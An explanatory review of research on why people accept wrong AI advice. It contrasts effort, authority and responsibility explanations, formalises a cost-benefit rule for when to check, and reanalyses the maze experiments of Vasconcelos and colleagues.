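# Verification cost and cognitive forcing: experiments on why people overrely on AI

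## Accepting wrong advice from an AI, and three explanations for it

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's advice when it is wrong. Psychologists and computer scientists study it by giving people a task along with an AI's suggested answers, some of which are deliberately wrong. The research began with pilots and cockpit automation in the 1990s and now covers chatbots, medical diagnosis and programming. People in these experiments often accept wrong suggestions, including ones they could have caught, and researchers disagree about why.

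*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) uses a maze task to study how people respond to AI advice. An online worker sees a maze on a 25-by-25 grid with four possible exits, only one of which leads out. The screen shows the exit an AI suggests and a coloured line tracing the path to it. In this example, the suggestion is wrong, and the line runs through a wall at one point. The worker can accept the suggestion, follow the line to look for a break, or ignore the AI and solve the maze alone. Accepting takes about a second and the other two options take longer, but the worker earns $4 for about 20 minutes either way.

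### What counts as overreliance

Overreliance is accepting an AI's wrong advice, such as choosing the wrong exit because the AI suggested it. Underreliance is the opposite error of rejecting correct advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues measure overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accept, so a person who accepts four out of five wrong suggestions has an overreliance of 80%. Older work on automation calls the two errors misuse and disuse.

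*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, points out that counting how often people agree with an AI is not enough to measure overreliance. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100. Someone who accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one agrees with it 80 times. Someone who accepts four answers in five at random also agrees about 80 times, but accepts about 16 of the 20 wrong answers.

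Overreliance is a behavior, whatever the person feels about the AI. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates it from trust because the intention to rely also depends on the wish to save time or avoid risk. A tired person can accept an AI's advice despite distrusting it.

Automation bias is the older human-factors term for giving an automated aid's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Skitka describes two errors that result from it. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary information. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the aid failed to flag it. Accepting a wrong suggestion is a commission error. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx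 (2026) add the condition that evidence against the machine must have been available to the person, as the wall is in the maze. A pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction when every instrument agrees with it has accepted wrong advice but isn't biased.

Verification cost is the time and mental effort it takes to find out whether a particular AI output is right. It is low when a user only has to trace a coloured line through a maze, but it can be high when they have to read a long chatbot answer closely enough to find the false sentence in it. In their Microsoft research review, *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu note that users often take fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy instead of checking the answer.

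### The standard experiment

Most of the experiments use a simulated AI, whose advice the experimenters script to control when and how it is wrong. A real system's errors could happen to fall on just the cases that people find hardest. Vasconcelos and colleagues made their AI right on exactly 80% of mazes and spread its errors over short, medium and long solutions so that participants could not spot a pattern. Participants practised alone, then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether they had got it right. They got no feedback in the main trials, because the experimenters did not want participants' opinions of the AI to shift during them.

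The AI's accuracy was set at 80% to roughly match that of people working alone, who solved 83.5% of the mazes in pilot studies. If the AI were far better than the person, accepting all its advice would be the best policy, and a high overreliance figure would mean little.

To find out how many errors an AI causes, researchers compare its users with a group that works without it. Skitka's team had students fly a simple simulated aircraft, half of them with an automated monitoring aid, and looked at six events that the aid failed to announce. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, so the aid rather than the difficulty of the events accounts for nearly all the misses.

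The comparison can also make a high rate of following wrong advice less alarming. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer springs to mind before the right one. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. Participants who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. But people working alone got only 45.8% of the puzzles right, so many participants would have given the same tempting answer without the chatbot. Accuracy with the faulty chatbot was 31.5%, about 14 points lower than for people working alone. That difference is an imperfect measure of the harm, since it includes the many trials on which people never opened the chat.

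Guessing produces agreement too. Someone who picks at random between two options agrees with a wrong AI half the time without relying on it at all, and with four options the figure is a quarter. Suppose that a share *r* of answers comes from people who simply take the AI's suggestion, while everyone else guesses among *k* options. Measured overreliance is then

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*.

Suppose participants agree with a wrong AI 60% of the time. If they guess at random whenever they don't rely on it, 20% of their answers came from reliance in a two-option task, but about 47% in a four-option one. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave their mazes four exits partly to reduce agreement by chance. But people who can do the task will agree with a wrong AI less often than random guessers would, and people facing a tempting wrong answer will agree more often, so the group working without the AI usually makes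 a better baseline than this calculation.

All of this assumes that each suggestion is clearly right or wrong. Passi and colleagues point out that a chatbot's answer may be partly right, or that nobody may have the correct answer available, and the usual measure works poorly in both cases.

### Effort, authority and responsibility

The three main explanations go back to a 1996 chapter by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 US Army research report, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues list them as the cognitive miser, authority and diffusion of responsibility hypotheses. Later researchers have refined each one.

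According to the effort account, people overrely on AI because checking its advice takes more effort than they expect it to be worth. The early version treats this as a weakness. "People like to take short cuts," Skitka said in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Vasconcelos and colleagues propose a stronger version, a cost-benefit model in which overreliance is a strategic choice, though often not a conscious one, that changes with the circumstances. They argue that in many earlier experiments, checking the AI's explanation took about as much work as doing the task from scratch, so people who skipped the check were only responding to how much work it would take. The same people rarely use a suggested auto-reply for an important email to their boss. If the account is right, overreliance should fall when checking gets easier or a right answer is worth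 more.

Dual-process theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman pioneered, separates fast, habitual thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. It adds a mechanism to the effort account: people accept a suggestion by default through fast thinking, and check it only when something triggers slow thinking. Cognitive forcing applies this idea by adding a step that interrupts quick acceptance. Critics find the two-way split too simple, and the effort account doesn't depend on it, since people may weigh the effort of checking against its benefits whatever mental processes they use.

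The authority account predicts that people will overrely on a machine even when checking takes no effort, because they rank its judgement above evidence they already have. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which the person never looks at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person sees it and follows the machine anyway, treating its judgement as more credible simply because of where it came from. A worker who notices the line crossing the wall and still picks that exit would be a clear case of strong automation bias. If a worker never traces the line, that is no evidence for the authority account, because the effort account explains the behaviour just as well.

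People often have high expectations of machines. Dzindolet and colleagues told students that they would get help spotting soldiers in 200 photographs, either from a computer program or from an earlier participant. Students expected about 14 errors from the program and about 46 from the person. But a high opinion of the aid may only give people a reason not to bother looking for themselves, in which case effort would again be the explanation. Skitka asked whether people fail to seek out contrary information or whether they notice it and discount it.

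Why people accept wrong advice may depend on how hard it is to get the information that contradicts it. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in early work by Skitka's group, belief in the computer's superior judgement strongly predicted compliance when the contradicting data were easy to see. When people had to look for the data, the group came to think that vigilance and effort mattered far more. If that is right, hiding the evidence in an experiment tilts the result towards the effort explanation.

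On the responsibility account, people overrely because they feel that the machine, or whoever deployed it, shares or carries responsibility for the result. The idea comes from research on groups. People cheer and clap less loudly in a crowd than alone, and someone who treats an automated aid as a teammate might make less effort in the same way. The account can also explain why people use a machine they don't believe is reliable. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think tools for predicting offenders' behaviour were especially reliable but preferred to use them because doing so lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues attribute this to institutional incentives rather than automation bias, but it still produces overreliance whenever the tool is wrong.

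It is unclear how common such cover-seeking is. Ibrahim and colleagues describe overreliance as typically unintended, with no plan to offload responsibility. That description fits the teammate version better than it fits the judges.

Participants' own reports do not show which explanation is right. Among 39 students in Skitka's study who had the aid, those who said that it let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66). So did those who said that it made their responses more accurate (0.59). The first result fits the responsibility explanation and the second fits the authority explanation, and the difference between them is too small in a group of that size to favour either explanation. The students also filled in the questionnaire after the flights, when some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves. Shaw and Nave's term for uncritical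 acceptance, "cognitive surrender", covers giving up judgement, effort and responsibility together, so it does not identify the cause.

### Other reasons for accepting a wrong answer

Some people check an AI's advice and still miss the error. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through six invented cases with ChatGPT available. Physicians whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors did significantly worse. Akhtar (2025) treats a larger gap between the groups' scores as a sign of stronger automation bias in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*. But a doctor who reads the advice carefully and lacks the knowledge to fault it widens the gap exactly as much as one who never reads it. Experimenters therefore need to know what people can do unaided. Vasconcelos and colleagues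 kept only the easy mazes that all their test solvers got right. They dropped any medium or hard maze that everyone solved, so some of the overreliance on those mazes may come from honest attempts that failed.

Another possible explanation is anchoring, in which seeing an answer first pulls a person's own estimate towards it. This can happen even when the person is working hard and has no special respect for machines. Experimenters can look for anchoring with a judge-first design, in which people record their own answer before seeing the AI's and can then revise it.

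The most awkward explanation is that accepting the advice was reasonable. Passi and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, in which a person is right 60% of the time at some task and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. It is sensible for the person to take the AI's answer when unsure, but if that answer turns out to be wrong, the usual measure counts this as overreliance. Fok and Weld would judge the person's strategy rather than the outcome.

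This objection largely does not apply to Skitka's flight study. The students knew that their gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not, so they had no good reason to side with the aid when the two conflicted. On average, they still followed 3.92 of its six wrong directives. Jovchevski and colleagues make the related point that a loan officer's low confidence in their own assessment does not make it reasonable to defer to a scoring system when the officer knows that the system's data underrepresent applicants like the current one.

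The maze task gives workers more reason to accept every suggestion. A worker who does so gets 80% of the mazes right, compared with 83.5% for people who solved them alone in the pilots. On a flat fee, the slightly lower accuracy doesn't reduce the worker's pay, and the worker never has to solve a maze.

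## The cost-benefit model and the predictions that can test it

Psychologists were studying how people trade accuracy against effort in the 1980s, long before anyone applied the idea to AI advice. Their work leads to a simple model of when a person should check AI advice, which helps identify which experimental results bear on the effort account of overreliance.

### Effort and accuracy before AI

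The same person will weigh a decision carefully on one occasion and take a shortcut on another. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson thought people pick a strategy partly for how accurate it is and partly for how little work it takes. To test this, they needed a measure of work. In *Effort and Accuracy in Choice*, Johnson and Payne (1985) looked at both sides of the trade-off and measured work by counting the elementary steps in a strategy, such as reading a number or comparing two numbers.

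Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, then simulated ten decision strategies on a computer. Some shortcuts were nearly as accurate as weighing all the information and took far fewer steps, but none did well on every kind of problem. Under time limits, several shortcuts did better than the thorough method. Someone who wants to make good decisions with little work therefore has to keep switching strategies.

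People do switch strategies when the task changes. Sixteen students chose among sets of four gambles on a screen that hid each payoff and probability until the student moved the mouse over its box. They opened an average of 35.0 boxes per choice with no time limit and 16.7 with a 15-second limit. They also opened fewer boxes when some outcomes were much more likely than others, because the unlikely outcomes mattered less. The time limit hurt their choices at first, but by the second half of the session they did about as well with it as without it.

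Peter Todd and Izak Benbasat applied the idea to computer programs that help people choose. *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Computer Based Decision Aids* (1991) reports three experiments that varied which parts of the work the program took over. Participants adapted their strategies to save effort. In *The Use of Information in Decision-Making* (1992), the same researchers recorded people thinking aloud and found that those with an aid used no more information than those without one, although designers had assumed that people with more computing power would analyse a problem in more depth. An AI that supplies the answer is an extreme case of such an aid, since it makes one strategy, accepting the answer, almost effortless.

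All of this work assumes that people would rather avoid mental effort, and later experiments tested that assumption directly. In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010), participants chose freely between more and less demanding courses of action. They preferred the less demanding ones even when both took the same time and carried the same risk of error, according to the summary in *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort*. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) measured the strength of this preference. People gave up substantial rewards to avoid a harder version of a memory task, and they gave up more as the load on memory increased. *Mental labour* (Kool and Botvinick, 2018) describes this line of research as behavioural economics applied to mental effort.

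The cost of checking varies from person to person. *Dispositional individual differences in cognitive effort investment* reports that Westbrook's participants discounted effort less if they scored high on need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, argue that effort can also add value. A few of the maze workers said they enjoyed the mazes, so checking may have cost them very little.

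Vasconcelos and colleagues applied this reasoning to overreliance. The main principle of their cost-benefit model, adapted from Todd and Benbasat, is that more people will use a strategy if it becomes easier or more rewarding relative to the others.

The cost-benefit model's least obvious prediction is that explanations should reduce overreliance mainly on hard tasks. Without an explanation, people can verify the AI's exit only by solving the maze themselves. A highlighted path lets them trace a line instead, which saves much work only when the maze is large. In the experiments, explanations did reduce overreliance mainly on hard mazes.

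### A rule for when to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues state their framework in words. The rule below is a simple formalisation of it, for a person who can either accept a suggestion outright or check it first. It uses five quantities:

- *q* is the chance, as the person sees it, that the suggestion is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that a check finds the error if there is one.
- *L* is what the person loses if a wrong answer goes through.
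- *k* is the cost of correcting an error after finding it.
- *c* is the cost of the check, in time and effort.

Accepting outright costs *qL* on average. Checking costs *c* every time, plus *k* for each error found and *L* for each error missed, which comes to *c* + *q*[*dk* + (1 − *d*)*L*]. Checking is the cheaper option when

*q* · *d* · (*L* − *k*) > *c*.

The left side is the average saving from a check. Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a check finds 90% of errors, an error costs 50 cents, correction is free and a check takes 5 cents' worth of effort. The saving is 0.2 × 0.9 × 50 = 9 cents, so the person should check. Each of the other rows changes only one quantity.

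| Change | Average saving from a check | Cost of a check | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 cents | 5 cents | Check |
| An error costs 1 cent (*L* = 1) | 0.18 cents | 5 cents | Accept |
| Checking takes more effort (*c* = 10) | 9 cents | 10 cents | Accept |
| Errors are rarer (*q* = 0.1) | 4.5 cents | 5 cents | Accept |
| Errors are harder to spot (*d* = 0.4) | 4 cents | 5 cents | Accept |
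| Correction costs 25 cents (*k* = 25) | 4.5 cents | 5 cents | Accept |

The stakes of 1 and 50 cents are the bonuses that Vasconcelos and colleagues paid per correct maze in one experiment, and 20% was their AI's usual error rate. The other figures are invented.

Because the model multiplies the stakes by the perceived chance that the AI is wrong, raising the stakes does little to make someone check if they think the AI is almost never wrong. The rule also gives each person a sharp cut-off, so raising the stakes from 50 to 60 cents changes nothing for someone who already checks at 50. A group of people with different verification costs will still respond gradually, as more of them cross their own cut-offs.

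The rule can also describe some kinds of cognitive forcing. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that these steps work by making it more costly to rely on the AI. Suppose a program makes users wait before they can accept, and they can use the wait to check. If waiting idly costs *a*, the extra cost of a check is only *c* − *a*. In the row where errors are rarer, an idle wait that costs 1 cent lowers the extra cost to 4 cents, below the 4.5 cents that a check saves. A wait that adds the same delay whether or not users check would make no difference.

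Experimenters can't directly measure these quantities in a real person, and *L* is the hardest to pin down. If only money mattered, the rule would predict that the maze workers on a flat fee never checked. But they did reject wrong exits, presumably because they cared about being right or liked the task. The rule can predict whether overreliance will rise or fall when an experimenter changes one of the quantities, but not how much overreliance to expect at a given rate of pay. The useful experiments are therefore those that change one of the quantities.

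### How long to check, and when to stop

Real checking is rarely a single step with a fixed price. A person can skim a report for one minute or pore over it for thirty. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the time needed to find it is random, with a mean of *t* minutes, and the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

*d* = 1 − e^(−*V*/*t*).

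Early minutes of search are the most productive. With *L* and *k* also in minutes, the first minute of checking saves about *q*(*L* − *k*)/*t* minutes on average. If that is less than one minute, even starting to check is a waste of time. Checking should therefore stop altogether once the AI's error rate falls below

*q*† = *t*/(*L* − *k*).

Above this threshold, the best checking time is *t* × ln(*q*/*q*†). In Lijo's example an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, and costs 600 minutes if it gets through, so the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. These are the results for someone who knows the AI's true error rate and checks for exactly the right length of time:

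| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Errors that get through, per 1,000 drafts | Share of wrong drafts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 8.5 | 4% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5 | 8% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 8.5 | 42% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 8.5 | 85% |
| 0.5% | None | 5 | 100% |

As the AI improves, the person saves time by checking less, so the same number of errors gets through until the person stops checking. Overreliance climbs from 4% to 100% over the same range, even though the person makes no mistake in deciding how much to check. A higher rate of overreliance on a more accurate AI is therefore not in itself a sign of bias. If people behave at all like this, experiments with an AI that is wrong one time in five will understate how often people accept the errors of a tool that is wrong one time in a hundred.

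Mistaken beliefs about the AI do cause losses. In Lijo's example, someone who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does, but still checks a little because the true rate is high enough, spends about 12 minutes less on each draft and lets through ten times as many errors. The net loss is 33.5 minutes, including the time someone spends dealing with the damage. Someone who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. Users would also have to check many drafts to learn that checking is unnecessary. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, a user would need to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

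The exact figures depend on the search formula and on the assumption that a draft contains at most one error that matters. With differently shaped detection curves, the number of errors that got through was no longer constant. Overtrust did not lead to more checking or fewer errors in any version Lijo tried.

Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers but has no data on people. A Claude model checked financial briefs that sometimes contained one wrong figure. Its instructions said that each lookup took 3 minutes and that an undetected error would waste ten hours. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so by the rule above (with *d* = 1 and *k* = 0) a full check is worthwhile when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs are wrong. When the instructions gave an error rate of 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three reviews out of four. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and from 10%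 upwards it did so in all of them. It hardly ever did a partial check, which fits the simple rule better than the search model. But the reviewer had these times in its instructions and did the arithmetic, whereas people deciding whether to reread a chatbot's answer don't have such figures and usually don't want to do the calculation.

### When skipping the check is rational

The closest published relative of the rule comes from Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. Their worker decides how often to hand a task to an AI and how hard to verify the result, and redoes the task after finding an error. The value of verifying, in their model, is

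(1 − *p*ₐ) · φ(*s*) · [(*b* + *ℓ*)*p*_w − *C*_w] − *C*_v(*s*).

Here *p*ₐ is the AI's chance of being right, so 1 − *p*ₐ corresponds to *q*. The detection function φ(*s*), which depends on verification effort *s*, corresponds to *d*, and the verification cost *C*_v(*s*) corresponds to *c*. The worker gains *b* from success and loses *ℓ* from failure, so success is worth *b* + *ℓ* more than failure. The model multiplies this difference by *p*_w, the worker's own chance of getting the task right, because repairs can fail. *C*_w, the cost of redoing the task, corresponds to *k*.

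Workers in this model are unbiased and choose well for themselves. Those who are poor at finding errors still find it worthwhile to hand over the task and barely check, and the quality of their work can fall as a result. The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks handed over, so the best share is normally all or none. A small difference in skill can therefore separate a worker who does everything by hand from one who delegates everything.

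The trouble arises because *L* is the loss to whoever makes the decision. In Huang and colleagues' numerical example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. The gap can be much wider. Suppose an error costs the employer $5 but costs the employee only some embarrassment, valued at 20 cents, with the other figures as in the first row of the worked example. A check saves the employee 3.6 cents on average but costs 5 cents, so the employee skips it. The same check would have saved the employer an average of 90 cents. This overreliance is a problem for the employer, but training the employee to be less trusting would not address its cause, which is that the employee loses little from an error.

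### Unwilling to check or unable to see the error

If *c* is high, a person who could find the error may still accept a wrong answer because checking doesn't seem worth the work. A person may also check and miss the error if *d* is low. Someone who checks accepts a share 1 − *d* of the wrong suggestions, and more motivation lowers that share only if it also improves the check.

Suppose two people use the same AI, which is wrong 20% of the time. Accepting a wrong suggestion costs them 50 cents, and checking a suggestion costs 5 cents. The first person catches 90% of errors when checking, and the second catches 40%. The first person checks and accepts 10% of wrong suggestions. Checking would save the second person only 4 cents on average, less than it costs, so they skip it and accept every wrong suggestion. If a check cost 3 cents instead, or an accepted error cost $5, the second person would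 check too, but would still accept 60% of wrong suggestions.

People who know that they can't spot errors have less reason to look, so inability also leads to unwillingness. An experimenter who sees only the final answers can't separate the two. Besides measuring what people can do unaided, the experimenter can record what they look at, as Lijo did with the AI reviewers. When the instructions gave the error rate as 3% and the true rate was 30%, wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the instructions were accurate. The lookup records showed that, for every miss, the reviewer had never opened a line that would have exposed the error. In all 20 reviews where the reviewer did open such a line, it corrected the figure, so the reviewers that missed errors were able to find them but had not looked.

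Comparable records for people are harder to get, and without them it is hard to choose a remedy for cases like that of the physicians misled by errors planted in ChatGPT's advice. Higher stakes might help any physicians who skimmed the advice, but any who didn't know enough to spot the errors would mostly read more carefully and still be wrong.

### What each account predicts

The table shows what each account of overreliance predicts when an experimenter changes one thing. The entries for the effort account follow from the rule. The authority and responsibility accounts are less precise, so their entries reflect the most natural reading of each, and a defender of either could dispute some of them.

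| Change in the experiment | Effort account | Authority account | Responsibility account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper checking | Overreliance falls | Little change if people discount what they find | Little change |
| Higher reward for a right answer | Falls, if people are able to find errors | Little change, or a rise among people who think the machine knows best | Falls only if the reward makes the result feel like the person's own |
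| Costlier correction | Rises | Little change | Little change, unless overruling the machine exposes the person to blame |
| Required first answer | Falls, because the person has already done much of the checking | People drop their own right answers for the machine's wrong ones | Falls if giving an answer makes people feel responsible for it |
| Accountability for the result | Falls, because an error now costs the person more | Little change | Falls, unless following the machine is the easier choice to defend |

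If overreliance falls when checking gets easier, that supports the effort account but doesn't rule out the others. Some people may have been saving effort while others were deferring to the machine, and easier checking would change only the first group's behaviour. The people who still accept wrong answers when checking takes almost no effort and almost always works are more informative, because the effort account can't easily explain their behaviour.

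Strong automation bias, in which people see the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway, would be the clearest evidence against a pure effort account. Such people have already checked the answer, so the verification cost *c* can't explain their choice. The correction cost *k* still can, because if fixing an error takes more effort than it is worth to the person (*k* greater than *L*), it makes sense to leave it. An experimenter therefore has to make correction easy as well. The maze task nearly does so. Seeing the line cross a wall doesn't reveal the right exit, but picking one of the other three at random takes no longer than accepting the AI's choice and has a one-in-three chance of being right.

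Varying the reward is another way to distinguish the accounts. The effort account predicts that people will check more when the bonus is bigger. But someone who sincerely believes the machine is the better judge, and wants the bonus, has good reason to follow it more closely. If overreliance rose with the bonus, that would be hard to reconcile with the effort account. No change would be ambiguous, because people who can't find the errors won't respond to money either.

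Having to answer first gives a person evidence of their own, though not always good evidence. Suppose the person and the AI are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, and a person who switches half the time is not being deferential. If the AI is instead right 95% of the time and the person still 80%, the AI is almost five times as likely as the person to be right when they disagree. Switching from a right answer to a wrong one counts as deference only when the person had better grounds for the original answer than for the AI's, for instance because they could see the AI's mistake.

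Accountability is the least decisive of the five changes. Both accounts predict that people will overrely less if they are told they will have to justify their answers. The effort account predicts this because an error becomes more costly, and the responsibility account because it becomes harder to feel that the machine is responsible. Both also predict more checking, so records of checking can't distinguish them. A better test would keep the bonus and the penalty the same for everyone and vary only who is said to be responsible for the result: the participant, the AI or the organisation that supplied it. If overreliance changed with the description, that would favour the responsibility account. Defenders of the effort account could still count blame as a cost and include it in *L*, but almost any result would fit the rule if *L* were defined that broadly.

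## Maze experiments that varied the cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their cost-benefit model in five online studies with 731 people. Four of the studies measured how often people accepted a wrong exit when the researchers changed the size of the maze, the form of the explanation or the pay. The fifth measured how much money people would give up to get an explanation.

The mazes were 10×10 squares (easy), 25×25 (medium) or 50×50 (hard). Some participants saw only the exit that the AI suggested. Others also saw the AI's path to that exit, which served as an explanation. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall.

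### Highlighted paths in easy, medium and hard mazes

Half of the 340 participants in Study 1 saw only the suggestion, and half also saw the path highlighted on the maze. Within each half, 85 people did a mix of easy and medium mazes and 85 did only hard ones. People with easy and medium mazes did 30 in the main trials, six of them with a wrong suggestion. People with hard mazes did 15, because those took longer.

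The researchers predicted that highlights would reduce overreliance in medium and hard mazes but not in easy ones. They found a clear reduction only in the hard mazes.

The size of that reduction is easy to misread, because the paper gives it as 1.74 with no unit. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *When Do XAI Methods Work?*, an earlier workshop paper on the same data, describe models with a logistic link, which means that the differences are in log-odds and not percentage points. A log-odds value *x* corresponds to an acceptance rate of

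1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

For hard mazes, the workshop paper's coefficients give 0.69 without highlights and −0.99 with them. That is a difference of 1.68, close to the later paper's 1.74. Converting all the coefficients gives these rates of overreliance:

| Maze | Suggestion only | With highlighted path |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (10×10) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Medium (25×25) | 20% | 9% |
| Hard (50×50) | 67% | 27% |

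These are estimates for a typical participant on a typical maze. Because people and mazes vary, the averages across all participants and mazes would be somewhat closer to 50%, and the actual rate in the easy mazes was probably above 0.3%.

In the easy mazes, people accepted so few wrong exits that highlights could hardly reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues present this as a replication of earlier studies in which explanations made no difference. But people in those studies often overrelied, so explanations had room to help, and their null results don't mean the same thing as this one.

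The failed prediction for medium mazes is closer to an inconclusive result than to evidence that highlights have no effect. Highlights reduced overreliance by an estimated half or so, but the 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true difference according to the model, is wide. At one end, the odds of accepting a wrong exit were eight times as high without highlights as with them. At the other end, the odds were about a quarter lower without them. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the medium mazes were not hard enough for highlights to save much work. That may be right, but they did not test whether the effect was larger in hard mazes than in medium ones, and the two intervals overlap a good deal.

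In an exploratory analysis, highlights also made people more accurate overall in the hard mazes. So people with highlights were not just rejecting more suggestions whether or not they were correct.

The researchers expected highlights to matter less to people with a high need for cognition, who might check even without help. They did not find this pattern in the hard mazes, and suggest that these mazes were so laborious that even people who enjoy thinking gave up on them. They did find it in the medium mazes, but only in an unplanned analysis.

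### Written directions and errors marked in blue

Study 2 tested whether an explanation has to be easy to use to reduce overreliance, or whether its presence or the information it adds is enough. The researchers recruited another 170 people and gave them the AI's path as written directions ("left, up, right, up...") beside the maze. They compared these people with the 170 who had seen highlights in Study 1.

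The written directions described the same kind of path as the highlights, but people had to match each word to a step in the maze. In both medium and hard mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong exit were about five times as high with written directions as with highlights. People did no better with written directions than with no explanation, but they also did no worse, which counts against the idea that people trust an AI more merely because it explains itself.

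Study 3 instead made the errors more obvious. It used only hard mazes and added two small groups. In one group, of 16 people, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall. In the other group, of 15 people, it continued past the wall in blue. The researchers wanted to know whether some overreliance would remain however obvious the mistake was.

| Explanation in hard mazes | People | Wrong exits accepted |
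|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 67% |
| Written directions | 85 | about 65% |
| Highlighted path | 85 | 27% |
| Highlight that stops at the wall | 16 | about 7% |
| Highlight that turns blue past the wall | 15 | 0% |

The 0% is the rate the researchers observed, and the other figures are conversions from their models. With only 15 people, the result is compatible with a true figure of up to 18% of people accepting at least one such error. The model can't narrow this range, because almost any large difference fits the data when nobody in a group accepts a wrong exit. Its estimate of the difference between no explanation and the blue path is 41.7, again in log-odds (not percentage points), with an interval from 5 to 154.

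Also, the people with blue paths may not have been checking anything. They had practised with the AI and received feedback, so they could have learned that blue meant "wrong" without looking at the wall. A real AI system that could colour its own mistakes blue could usually correct them instead. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude from the result only that people are unlikely to agree with an AI when they know it is wrong.

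The comparisons in Studies 2 and 3 are weaker than the one in Study 1 because the researchers recruited the new groups separately and compared them with the Study 1 participants, instead of assigning people to the old and new groups at random. If the people who saw highlights in Study 1 happened to be unusually careful, highlights would have looked better in all three studies.

### Paying more for a right answer

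Study 4 is the best evidence that some people could have caught the errors but didn't bother. Its 114 new participants did hard mazes for a bonus. Each right answer earned 1 cent on half of the mazes and 50 cents on the other half. Eight right answers at the higher rate would pay $4, as much as the usual fee for a whole session.

People accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was 50 cents than when it was 1 cent, a difference of 0.93 in log-odds (interval 0.41 to 1.46). Someone who accepted half of the wrong exits for 1 cent would accept about 28% for 50 cents. A higher bonus can't make a wall easier to see, so at least part of the overreliance at 1 cent came from people not trying hard enough.

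The result also counts against a simple version of the authority account, which predicts no such fall.

Half of the participants in Study 4 had highlighted paths, and highlights again reduced overreliance. They had a much larger effect than the bonus, lowering the log-odds of accepting a wrong exit by 2.47, enough to take someone from accepting half of the wrong exits to accepting about 8%. Because the participants were new, this replicates the main result of Study 1.

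Every participant in Study 4 was offered both bonuses, in two blocks. The researchers chose this design because people judge a payment by comparing it with another, but participants may also have inferred which mazes they were supposed to care about. The preregistration, the plan filed before the study, did not specify the blocks. The analysis of the bonus also combines participants who saw highlights with those who didn't, so it doesn't show whether money mattered more when checking was hard work. Later experiments on rewards have used other tasks and payment schemes.

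### Putting a price on an explanation

Study 5 was designed to measure directly how much people valued an explanation. It used an adapted form of cognitive effort discounting, the method Westbrook, Kester and Braver had used to measure the monetary value people placed on a harder memory task. In this method, people choose between a harder task for more money and an easier one for less, and researchers adjust the lower payment until they have no preference.

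In Study 5, participants chose between two maze tasks. The harder one gave them only the AI's suggestion and paid 100 credits. The easier one also gave them an explanation and at first paid 50 credits. The offer for the easier task went up after a participant chose the harder one and down after they chose the easier one. Each change was meant to be half the size of the last.

Suppose someone would give up 30 credits for an explanation, and so takes the easier task whenever it pays more than 70. The five choices would go like this:

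| Offer for the easier task | Choice | Next offer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Harder task | 75 |
| 75 | Easier task | 62.5 |
| 62.5 | Harder task | 68.75 |
| 68.75 | Harder task | 71.9 |
| 71.9 | Easier task | 70.3 |

The final offer is 70.3 credits, so the procedure prices the explanation at 29.7 credits, very close to the true value of 30.

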